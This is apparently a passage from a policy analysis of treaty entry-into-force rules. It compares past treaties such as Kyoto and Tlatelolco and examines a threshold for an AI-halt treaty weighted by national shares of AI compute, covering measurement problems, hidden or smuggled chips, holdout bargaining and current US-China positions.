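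Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1968 but did not waive its entry-into-force conditions, so the treaty did not bind it. Argentina did not ratify for many years. The two were rivals with the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, and neither wanted to accept the ban on nuclear weapons alone. Both became full parties only in 1994, after they had settled their nuclear rivalry by other means. Cuba was the last country in the region to ratify, in 2002.

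Argentina and Brazil could therefore delay their own obligations for a quarter of a century, but they could not delay Mexico's. The waiver suited states that were willing to give up nuclear weapons whatever their neighbours did. It would have been less useful for Kyoto, whose members wanted their competitors to be bound too.

### Rule or depth?

The next table separates the time that states took to meet the conditions from the delay written into each treaty.

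| Treaty | Rule | From adoption until states met the conditions | Built-in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, two-thirds of consumption | about 1 year 3 months | fixed earliest date |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, 55% of world emissions | 10 months | 30 days |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, 55% of Annex I CO₂ | 6 years 11 months | 90 days |
| Ballast water | 30 states, 35% of tonnage | 12 years 7 months | 12 months |
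| Ship recycling | 15 states, 40% of tonnage, recycling capacity | 14 years 1 month | 24 months |
| High Seas | 60 states | 2 years 3 months | 120 days |
| Law of the Sea | 60 states | 10 years 11 months | 12 months |
| Kyoto's second period | 144 parties | 7 years 10 months | 90 days |
| Test ban | 44 named states | not met after 30 years | 180 days |
| Tlatelolco | waivable | 1 year 2 months | none |

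The type of rule does not by itself determine how quickly a treaty enters into force. A threshold of 60 ratifications took two years to meet in one case and eleven in another, and the ballast water convention was slow to enter into force even though no single state could block it.

Depth, meaning how much a treaty requires its members to change, does not determine how quickly it enters into force either. The Montreal Protocol required large cuts and entered into force quickly. So did the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, a complete prohibition that needed 40 ratifications and was in force within eighteen months. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that treaty, but it could enter into force without them because its threshold only counted ratifications. Most of the 144 countries needed for Kyoto's second period did not have to make any new cuts, yet they were slow to ratify,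 perhaps because so little depended on it.

The explanation that fits best combines a treaty's obligations with its entry-into-force rule. The obligations largely determine which governments refuse, and the rule determines how a refusal affects the others. Under Kyoto's rule, one government's refusal gave Russia a veto, while the landmine treaty took effect even though several great powers refused to join. The test ban treaty has both a demanding obligation and a rule that lets a single refusal block its entry into force.

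Ten or so treaties are enough to disprove a general claim, such as that treaties requiring only a set number of ratifications always enter into force quickly, but too few to measure how much each cause contributes. These cases are also well known for being unusually quick or slow, and the sample omits treaties that negotiators abandoned before adoption. Drafters tend to require wider participation when the obligations are expensive, so a slow treaty with a high threshold might have been slow under any rule. A better test would use several hundred treaties and have readers score the obligations in each text before seeing its dates.

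Applying a different rule to a treaty's actual ratification dates avoids part of this problem, because the obligations stay the same. If 55 ratifications had been the only requirement, Paris would have entered into force two weeks earlier, and Kyoto two and a half years earlier, in August 2002. This method assumes that governments would have ratified on the same dates under either rule. That is doubtful for the European Union and Japan, because under the count-only rule the Protocol could have entered into force without Russia.

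## Share of AI compute as the weight in a threshold

An AI treaty could reuse Kyoto's weight condition and measure AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, instead of emissions. It might enter into force 90 days after states with at least 55 per cent of the world's AI compute had ratified it:

weight of the ratifying states = AI compute of the states that have ratified ÷ AI compute of all states

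Analysts usually measure total compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI.

### Entry conditions, training limits and halt triggers

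Many proposals for AI treaties already contain a compute threshold, but it limits what members may do rather than determining when the treaty takes effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes the usual approach as a limit on the compute used to train a single model, measured by the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

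A training limit applies to the total number of operations in one run, while a weight condition would measure how many operations a country's chips can perform per second. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years on 16 H100s at full speed, and less than a day on 16,000.

A halt trigger, by contrast, is the event or decision that starts a halt under a treaty already in force. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency pause a training run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. Drafters also need a rule for loosening the limits later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely resume. A treaty could use compute shares to decide when it enters into force and a different test, such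 as a safety test, to decide when to start a halt and when to loosen the limits.

### Entry rules in existing drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, whichever two states ratify. Fiji and Tuvalu could bring its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP into force, but it would bind only them. If the United States and Belgium ratified first, American companies would have to stop such training while Chinese ones could carry on. A cautious government would therefore wait until its rival was ready to ratify on the same day, as the United States and China did with the Paris Agreement. Governments would have to rely on diplomacy for the assurance that a higher threshold would provide in the treaty itself.

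The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights also bases its threshold on the number of states. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people, published a more detailed draft in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which other states with significant power could join later. The main text gives no formula for entry into force, but it calls the two countries "essential stakeholders", so in practice the plan needs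 both. An earlier MIRI text, the If Anyone Builds It draft, has a 15-member council. It gives seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, Britain and France, which reflects diplomatic rank more than compute.

No published proposal appears to weight ratifications by share of compute, so the rest of this analysis concerns a rule that nobody has drafted in detail.

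### Measured shares

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) has the newest estimate by country. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China, and about 18 per cent in the rest of the world. Epoch AI based the estimate on customs records and data on domestic production.

An older estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, counts known computing clusters by location. It gives the United States about three-quarters of their combined performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The newer estimate of 10 per cent for China measures chip deliveries, so the difference between the two figures does not show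 that China's share fell.

A third way to measure each country's share is by who owns the compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total American share must be higher than that of the five companies, because other American firms also own chips.

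There is much less data on who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and gives no national shares. Another approach is to count only the compute used to train leading models. The writer Dror Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute.

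All of these figures are uncertain. Chip companies mostly do not disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue and other evidence. The negotiators' choice of unit could also roughly double China's weight. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes China's share from the same ownership database but measures it in electrical power instead of operations, and gets about 11 per cent instead of 5, probably because China's chips do less work per watt.

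Even the H100-equivalent has more than one definition. Epoch AI bases it on 8-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations, which are more precise and slower. A chip designed mainly for one kind of arithmetic would have a different weight under each definition.

### Location, ownership and use

Under Kyoto it was usually obvious which country a tonne of carbon dioxide belonged to, but a chip can have links to three countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, put Nvidia servers in data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Those chips would count towards the host country's share if assigned by location, Singapore's if assigned by ownership and China's if assigned by use.

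Such differences are common across the industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They warn that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

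Weighting countries by the compute located on their territory fits a treaty's obligations best. A government can inspect a building on its territory, cut off its power or seal it, whoever owns the equipment inside. The MIRI drafts would make each country responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction, so a location-based weight would count the same chips that ratification puts under control. It would also give some weight to countries that host large data centres for foreign companies.

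Assigning compute by ownership would count American companies' data centres abroad towards the United States' share. The United States can regulate those companies, but it cannot send inspectors to another country without that country's consent. Companies can also easily rearrange ownership on paper by setting up a subsidiary or a joint venture, and some AI data centres already have several owners.

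In principle, a weight based on who uses the compute would track the danger most closely, because the developer decides what to train. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a cloud company can switch a cluster from one customer to another far faster than a treaty body could update its records. Cloud companies would also have to reveal their customers before any treaty obliged them to.

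### Two leading states and one percentage

With every state willing to ratify, the slack is 100 minus the threshold, and a state is indispensable if its share is larger than that. If the two leading states have shares *a* and *b*, with *b* the smaller, both are indispensable only if

threshold > 100 − b

Suppose one state has 70 per cent of AI compute and another has 15 per cent. The first state can meet a 55 per cent threshold alone. It can also block the treaty, because the other states together have only 30 per cent. The second state becomes indispensable only if the threshold is above 85 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with the measured shares and with Kyoto's emissions.

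| Basis for the weights | Largest share (%) | Second share (%) | Largest state indispensable above (%) | Both indispensable above (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
| Compute delivered since 2022, by destination | 72 | 10 | 28 | 90 |
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 25 | 85 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | at least 70 | 5 | 30 or less | 95 |
| Kyoto: 1990 emissions of Annex I parties | 36.1 | 17.4 | 63.9 | 82.6 |

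The two states are the United States and China in the compute rows, and the United States and Russia in the last row. When governments adopted Kyoto, no state could block or meet a 55 per cent threshold alone. With compute as the weight, the United States could do both. If it refused to ratify, no combination of other states could bring the treaty into force, whereas Kyoto entered into force without the United States because Russia's ratification brought the total above 55 per cent.

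A 55 per cent threshold would therefore leave the decision to the United States and make China's ratification irrelevant to entry into force. That seems a poor design for a treaty meant to stop a race between the two countries.

Raising the threshold creates a different difficulty. With shares of 72 and 10 per cent, China is indispensable only above 90 per cent, but the two countries together have only 82. Any threshold that required China would also require other countries with more than 8 points between them. For a threshold to need both leading states and nobody else, it must be above 100 − b and no higher than a + b, which is possible only if

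a + 2b > 100

The newest shares give 72 + 20 = 92, so no such threshold exists. The older figures by location give 75 + 30 = 105, so any threshold above 85 and up to 90 per cent would work. The ownership figures fall well short of 100. A difference of a few points in China's share therefore determines whether a single percentage can do what drafters would probably want, and the available data cannot settle that difference.

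Drafters could avoid this by naming the two states, though the nuclear test ban treaty has not entered into force because some of the states it names have not ratified it. They could also require ratification by every state with more than a given share of compute. With a cut-off of 8 per cent, China would have to ratify if the treaty counted chips by location, but might not have to if it counted them by ownership.

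### What the condition could deliver

The main benefit of a weight condition would be to assure each government that its rivals are bound too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A government that expects this will hesitate to ratify alone. With a weight condition, it could ratify early but would not have to stop until enough others had joined.

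But the assurance would be lopsided. With the newest shares, any threshold above 28 per cent guarantees China that the treaty will not bind it until it also binds the United States. The United States gets the same guarantee about China only if the threshold is above 90 per cent. A seemingly neutral 55 per cent threshold would therefore protect China, which is behind, but not the United States, which leads.

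A weight condition could also ensure that the treaty covers most of the world's compute. Chips are so concentrated that a few ratifications could be enough, whereas Miotti's rule guarantees almost no coverage. With a 90 per cent threshold, the states outside would together have at most a tenth of the compute when the treaty took effect. A count condition would add little coverage, though it might make the treaty look less like a private arrangement between two powers.

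The third benefit is that governments could agree on the text before they were ready to act on it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and they want measures ready for "rapid adoption" if leaders change their minds. Governments could negotiate definitions, inspection rules and training limits now, and the obligations would begin once the threshold was met. Kyoto's rulebook shows that such preparation can save time.

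However, a delay in taking effect would do more harm than it did under Kyoto, whose targets began almost three years after the protocol entered into force. The training that an AI treaty was meant to halt could happen before the treaty took effect. Finke reports that companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. During a delay as long as Kyoto's, a reluctant state could build several generations of these data centres.

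The agreed compute limits would also go out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. If a treaty waited years to enter into force, it would need a quick way to revise its limits, or governments would have to renegotiate the part they had hoped to settle in advance.

### Compute as a measure of danger

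Compute is an attractive measure because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. States without many chips cannot at present train the most capable models, so ranking states by compute broadly identifies the two countries that matter most.

Share of AI compute is a loose measure of frontier development, because most AI compute does not train frontier models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, the five developers used a little under a third of about 20 million. They also use much of their compute to answer customers' questions. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. Google and Meta also need chips for advertising and recommending content. A country could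 therefore have a large weight because its companies use many chips for services such as video recommendation.

Better algorithms weaken the link further. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues put the annual fall at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). After three years, the same capability would need 1/27 of the compute at the first rate and about 1/216 at the second. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving even if compute is capped below the level developers commonly use.

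Anthropic's experience supports this. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that progress in algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit of 10²⁷, which two of the four proposals that give figures use, would not have stopped any of them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

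This evidence is a stronger objection to using compute to limit training than to using it as a weight. If every country benefits equally from better algorithms, each country's share of the world's capability stays the same. Compute becomes a poor weight only when some countries use their chips much better than others. That is possible, since companies keep their best methods secret, but published research and open models narrow the gap.

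A more serious problem is that a threshold based on shares suits climate change better than AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a climate treaty that covers 90 per cent of emissions addresses about 90 per cent of the problem. But a treaty against superintelligence may fail because of a single project outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that what matters is how many chips go unmonitored, however small a fraction of the world's stock they are.

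One per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Those chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours if linked together and run at half their rated speed. A treaty covering 99 per cent of the world's compute could therefore still leave its members facing a capable rival. As the world's stock grows, the remaining 1 per cent will also amount to more chips.

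How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty aims to slow a race between the leading developers, a high share of compute is a good sign that it will work. If it aims to prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous system, meeting the threshold can show only that the treaty is worth starting. Prevention would also require export controls, inspections and pressure on outsiders.

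Raw speed may also become a worse measure of what chips can do. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, depend on memory and the connections between chips as well as operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If some countries' chips improved faster in memory and connections, a weight based on operations per second would miss the difference.

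### Fixed or updated weights

Kyoto's fixed weights gave governments a stable target, but fixed weights would be harder to justify for AI. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 per cent of the compute in place at the end of a year was added during that year.

Growth has slowed somewhat, with sales of new capacity now rising about 2.5-fold a year. But even if the total only doubled each year, weights fixed at adoption would cover less than 1 per cent of the world's compute after seven years, the time Kyoto took to enter into force. This matters because countries' stocks grow at different rates. The five largest American owners raised their combined share from 63 to 71 per cent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

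It is uncertain whether China's share will rise or fall. Europe 2031 assumes that it will rise from 11 to 15 per cent of world capacity, measured in power, by 2031. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. China's share could determine whether a given threshold can be met without its ratification.

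Updating the weights would avoid this problem, but states' shares could then change while governments were preparing to ratify. Suppose the ratifying states have 56 per cent of the world's compute. If their capacity grows 2.5-fold in the next year and everyone else's grows 3.3-fold, their share falls to 49 per cent. Under a 55 per cent threshold, a government planning to ratify could find that its ratification was no longer enough because its rivals had built more capacity. Shifting shares caused milder trouble for the ballast water convention when ships changed registries, and tonnage is much easier to verify than compute.

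A reasonable compromise would be to recalculate the shares once a year, on a date fixed in the treaty, so that governments would know the target for twelve months at a time. Once the treaty has met the threshold, it should remain in force even if its members' share later falls below it. Otherwise a non-member could end everyone else's obligations by building data centres.

### Hidden chips

Kyoto's table used reports that governments had already filed under the climate convention. AI has no equivalent treaty, and the drafts would begin collecting the data only after entry into force, while a compute-weighted condition would need it before then. Miotti would have parties report the amount and location of their hardware themselves. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives parties 120 days after entry into force to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

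Governments would have reason to exaggerate their compute to gain bargaining power, or to hide some of it to avoid inspection or keep training AI models. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips even if both volunteered information.

The effect of hiding compute depends on which state hides it. Suppose ratifying states have 86 units of compute and the declared world total is 100, which meets an 85 per cent threshold. If a state outside the treaty has another 10 hidden units, the true share is 86 ÷ 110, or 78 per cent, and the treaty has started with less coverage than its members believed. If a ratifying state hides chips, the official share is too low and the treaty starts late or not at all.

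Smuggling alone could cause large errors in estimates of a country's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total. China's share of world compute is roughly 7 per cent if the low figure is added to what Chinese companies are known to own, and 13 per cent if the high figure is added. The threshold that would make China indispensable could therefore be anywhere from 87 to 93 per cent, before counting other sources of error.

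Customs records cannot settle each country's share of compute, because smugglers try to stay out of them. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A table based on Malaysian records would credit Malaysia with chips that had probably left the country.

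Physical audits are not conclusive either. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's purchases in late 2025 and at first could not find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips, according to Grunewald. It later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the manufacturer had this much trouble with one customer, a treaty secretariat would struggle to certify national totals to within a percentage point. Remote checks of a chip's location might help, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports growing interest in them among American policymakers. But Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably evade them if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

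The best remedy would be a separate, earlier agreement on reporting, as the climate convention preceded Kyoto. Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could produce the first table of national compute. Negotiators could also set the threshold a few percentage points away from the level at which any major state's ratification becomes indispensable, so that ordinary measurement errors would not determine which states could block the treaty.

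### Building chips to gain weight

Updating the weights would reward a state for acquiring more of the compute that the treaty is supposed to restrain, but the reward would be hard to earn. A state with 10 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could reach 15 per cent by adding about 1.2 million, if nobody else added any. If everyone else's capacity grew 2.5-fold, the state would have to nearly quadruple its own.

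Few states could obtain that many chips. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that chip production now limits AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Companies and governments also have much stronger reasons to buy chips than a few points of treaty weight. The condition would probably cause very little extra construction.

Relabelling existing chips would be a cheaper way to gain weight in the threshold. Under an ownership rule, a company could transfer its servers to a subsidiary in another country without moving them. Under a use rule, it could sign a rental contract just before the count. Location is harder to manipulate because someone has to build a data centre and supply it with power, though a host government could attract foreign data centres with subsidies. Drafters could keep most last-minute changes from affecting the weights by averaging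 several earlier counts, but the table would then be somewhat older.

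## Bargaining by indispensable states under a compute-weighted threshold

A state that can stop a treaty does not automatically gain anything by it. To hold an AI treaty hostage, a state would need four things to be true:

1. The treaty cannot enter into force without its ratification.
2. Other governments believe that it might refuse, or delay for a long time.
3. They want the treaty badly enough to pay for it.
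4. Waiting costs it less than it costs them.

The concentration of AI compute makes the first premise easy to satisfy, at least for the United States. The third premise is doubtful at present. The European Union wanted Kyoto to enter into force, so it sent ministers to Moscow to plead for ratification and softened its trade demands. Neither Washington nor Beijing has asked for a halt to AI development, and a state cannot win concessions for ratifying a treaty that nobody wants. The argument therefore applies to a future in which some powerful governments have become alarmed about AI and others have not.

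### What a state gains while the treaty waits

Russia gained little from the delay in Kyoto's entry into force. Its emissions were already far below its target, so the delay spared it no cuts, and it could not sell its surplus allowances under the treaty until the treaty was in force. Delay was useful mainly because the European Union would make concessions to end it. A state that trains AI models benefits from delay directly, because it can keep building what it wants until a halt takes effect.

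However, under a weight condition, the treaty binds no state, not even those that ratified early, until states with enough compute have ratified. A state that refuses to ratify therefore gains on the others only if it speeds up its training or they slow theirs, perhaps because they have passed domestic laws or started moving their chips into monitored sites. A leader six months ahead that slowed to half speed while it waited for its rival to ratify would lose its lead in a year.

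If willing states stop training AI before the treaty enters into force, the holdout gains an advantage over them. If they continue, the holdout gains no such advantage, but the training that the treaty was meant to prevent goes ahead everywhere. Kyoto's supporters did not face this dilemma, because Russia gained almost no advantage when the European Union set up its carbon market early.

A state that withholds ratification can also gain without overtaking anyone. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. A model finished the week before entry into force might therefore stay in use, even though it would have been illegal if finished a week later. This gives a government a reason to delay ratification if its companies are halfway through a large training run. Drafters could remove that reason by applying the limits to every model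 trained after the treaty's adoption, but inspectors would then have to determine when each model was trained.

The natural reply is that a state that fears an AI catastrophe also loses by waiting. MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft agreement relies on this point, arguing that superintelligent AI created anywhere would threaten the security of every state. The two effects can be put together:

monthly gain from waiting = value of another month's training − added monthly risk of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe

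Suppose a government values another month of training at 2 units and avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000. It expects to gain from delaying ratification as long as it thinks each month of delay raises the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points. If it puts the increase at 0.1 points, it expects a net gain of 1 unit a month, and at 0.3 points it expects a net loss of 1.

The reply is right about governments that are frightened enough, but the fear required can be considerable. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a little under 0.1 per cent a month, so in this example a government could accept the estimate and still prefer to wait. If it thought a catastrophe would be three times as bad, it would want to ratify at once. The result depends entirely on the example's invented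 numbers, which is a reason not to assume that fear alone will lead every state to ratify.

Fear of AI also affects the other side of the bargain, since the government that worries least can hold out longest. Two equally frightened sides could still both hold out, each hoping the other will give way first, while the risk they fear continues.

Delay could also make the treaty less useful. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks to loosen, which would make a halt harder to verify. If a state held out too long, other governments might no longer offer concessions for its ratification.

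### The largest holder, the host and the bloc

A state or group can become indispensable in different ways, and its bargaining power differs accordingly. These examples use invented shares.

| | Shares of AI compute (%) | Threshold (%) | Slack if all are willing (points) | Who can block the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holder | A 70, B 15, others 15 | 55 | 45 | A |
| Middle-sized host | A 50, B 20, H 12, six others with 3 each | 70 | 30 | A at first; A and H once B refuses |
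| Small holders | A 60, B 20, five others with 4 each | 85 | 15 | A, B, or any four of the five |

The largest holder has the most training to stop, so some of what it asks for may be fair compensation. Suppose A values a halt at 50 but expects it to cost 80, while the other states would together gain 60. A needs 30 to break even. If the two sides split the remaining gain of 30 equally, A receives 45, of which 30 is compensation and 15 is hold-up. If A instead valued the halt at 110, it would gain 30 from ratifying without any payment. An equal split of the total gain of 90 would then give A a payment of 15, all of it hold-up. The other governments cannot easily tell these situations apart, because A will insist in both that the halt is expensive.

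H's position is closest to Russia's. If every state is willing to ratify, the treaty can enter into force without H. B's refusal cuts the slack from 30 points to 10, which makes H's 12 points indispensable.

But H may not keep its veto for long. Russia's weight came from its 1990 emissions, which nobody could take away, whereas H's comes from chips that it probably has to import. If A controls the supply and cuts H off, and everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year (about the recent rate of growth in chip sales), H's share falls from 12 per cent to about 5. The slack without B is then about 8 points, so the treaty can enter into force without H. H loses its veto this way only if the treaty updates its weights.

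In the last example, no three of the five small holders can block the treaty, because their combined 12 points are less than the slack of 15, but any four can, because they hold 16. Suppose four of them form a bloc and demand 10 each, or 40 in total. The willing states can offer one member 12. If it accepts, the treaty enters into force and the other three get nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to settle first, and the bloc will last only if something else holds it together, such as a common government or a shared dependence on one ally.

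The Netherlands and Taiwan could do a great deal to help or frustrate a halt, even with few chips of their own. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it, so it probably could not ratify the treaty. Drafters would have to secure its cooperation in some other way.

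### What a holdout could demand

China would most likely demand access to better chips. It has criticised American semiconductor export controls for constraining its companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as second-tier and said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chips. If so, an offer of more H200s would be worth little in a bargain, and China would presumably ask for better chips.

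Chips are an awkward inducement to offer a holdout state. If delivered before ratification, they would help it train AI models faster and, under updated weights, increase its veto power. They would also be hard to recover if it then declined to ratify. It would be safer to deliver them after entry into force and only to monitored sites. MIRI's draft would make sales of advanced chips subject to tracking and approval anyway.

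Lifting sanctions is a better inducement, since governments can reimpose them if the other side breaks its word. But sanctions usually serve other purposes, and a government that lifts them gives those up. An indispensable state could also seek political concessions. At their November meeting, Xi Jinping pressed Donald Trump on Taiwan as well as AI. Nothing indicates that either leader linked the two issues, but a Chinese government with a veto over an AI treaty might link them.

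A holdout could instead ask for changes to the treaty. Russia did this at Marrakesh, where it won extra forest credits that weakened the treaty slightly. An exemption from an AI treaty could do far more harm, because one exempt project might produce the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. MIRI's draft allows specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and a government could press for a broad reading of "narrow".

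Weaker limits would look fairer because they would apply to everyone. Raising the limit on a training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations would equal about two years of progress in algorithms if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or about fifteen months if it falls sixfold a year.

A third state might also demand a seat on the governing council. The council in MIRI's draft decides unanimously, so a new member would have a veto for as long as the treaty lasted. That would be worth much more than the veto over entry into force, which a state can use only once.

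### Leaving after entry into force

A state keeps some bargaining power after it ratifies, because it can threaten to leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew from Kyoto with effect from December 2012, two weeks before the first target period ended. The Protocol stayed in force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

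An AI treaty could be dangerous if it stayed in force after a large holder of compute withdrew. If a state with 70 per cent of the world's compute left, the other members would remain bound while most of the world's chips were outside the treaty, and they would probably leave too. Drafters could let members suspend their obligations whenever a large holder withdraws. This would be fairer to the remaining members, but it would allow that holder to bring down the whole treaty by leaving.

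MIRI's draft is designed to make withdrawal unattractive. A state must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must cooperate with any steps the treaty's technical body and council take to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to develop superintelligence. After it leaves, the draft authorises members to impose sanctions or, as a last resort, take cyber or military action if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

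This would probably work against a middle-sized host, but it is much harder to imagine inspectors dismantling American or Chinese data centres over their government's objections. In a council of two that decides unanimously, a departing member could presumably veto measures against itself unless the rules took away its vote. The clause would still have some value, because it would give the remaining leading state a year's warning in which to respond, longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause might gain.

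### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Before their meeting in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi said both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The United States and China agreed to two modest steps. They will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from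 escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks but did not propose limits on training. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

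The clearest result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if they do, a rule about who launches an attack would not limit how capable AI becomes.

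Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

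An American refusal to ratify a halt would therefore be believable, and on Bessent's reasoning the United States would give up its best defence by stopping. China's position is harder to read. Xi sounds more willing to accept boundaries, but that carries little risk for him while the United States rejects them. His government would have to show its real position only if Washington changed its mind.

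### The Senate

A treaty with binding limits would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block it if all 100 voted. Voluntary limits like those of the Paris Agreement would avoid the vote, but they would give China no assurance. Congress could instead approve binding limits by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with an interim agreement limiting Soviet and American nuclear missiles. Other countries could treat the United States as equally bound whether the Senate alone or both houses gave approval.

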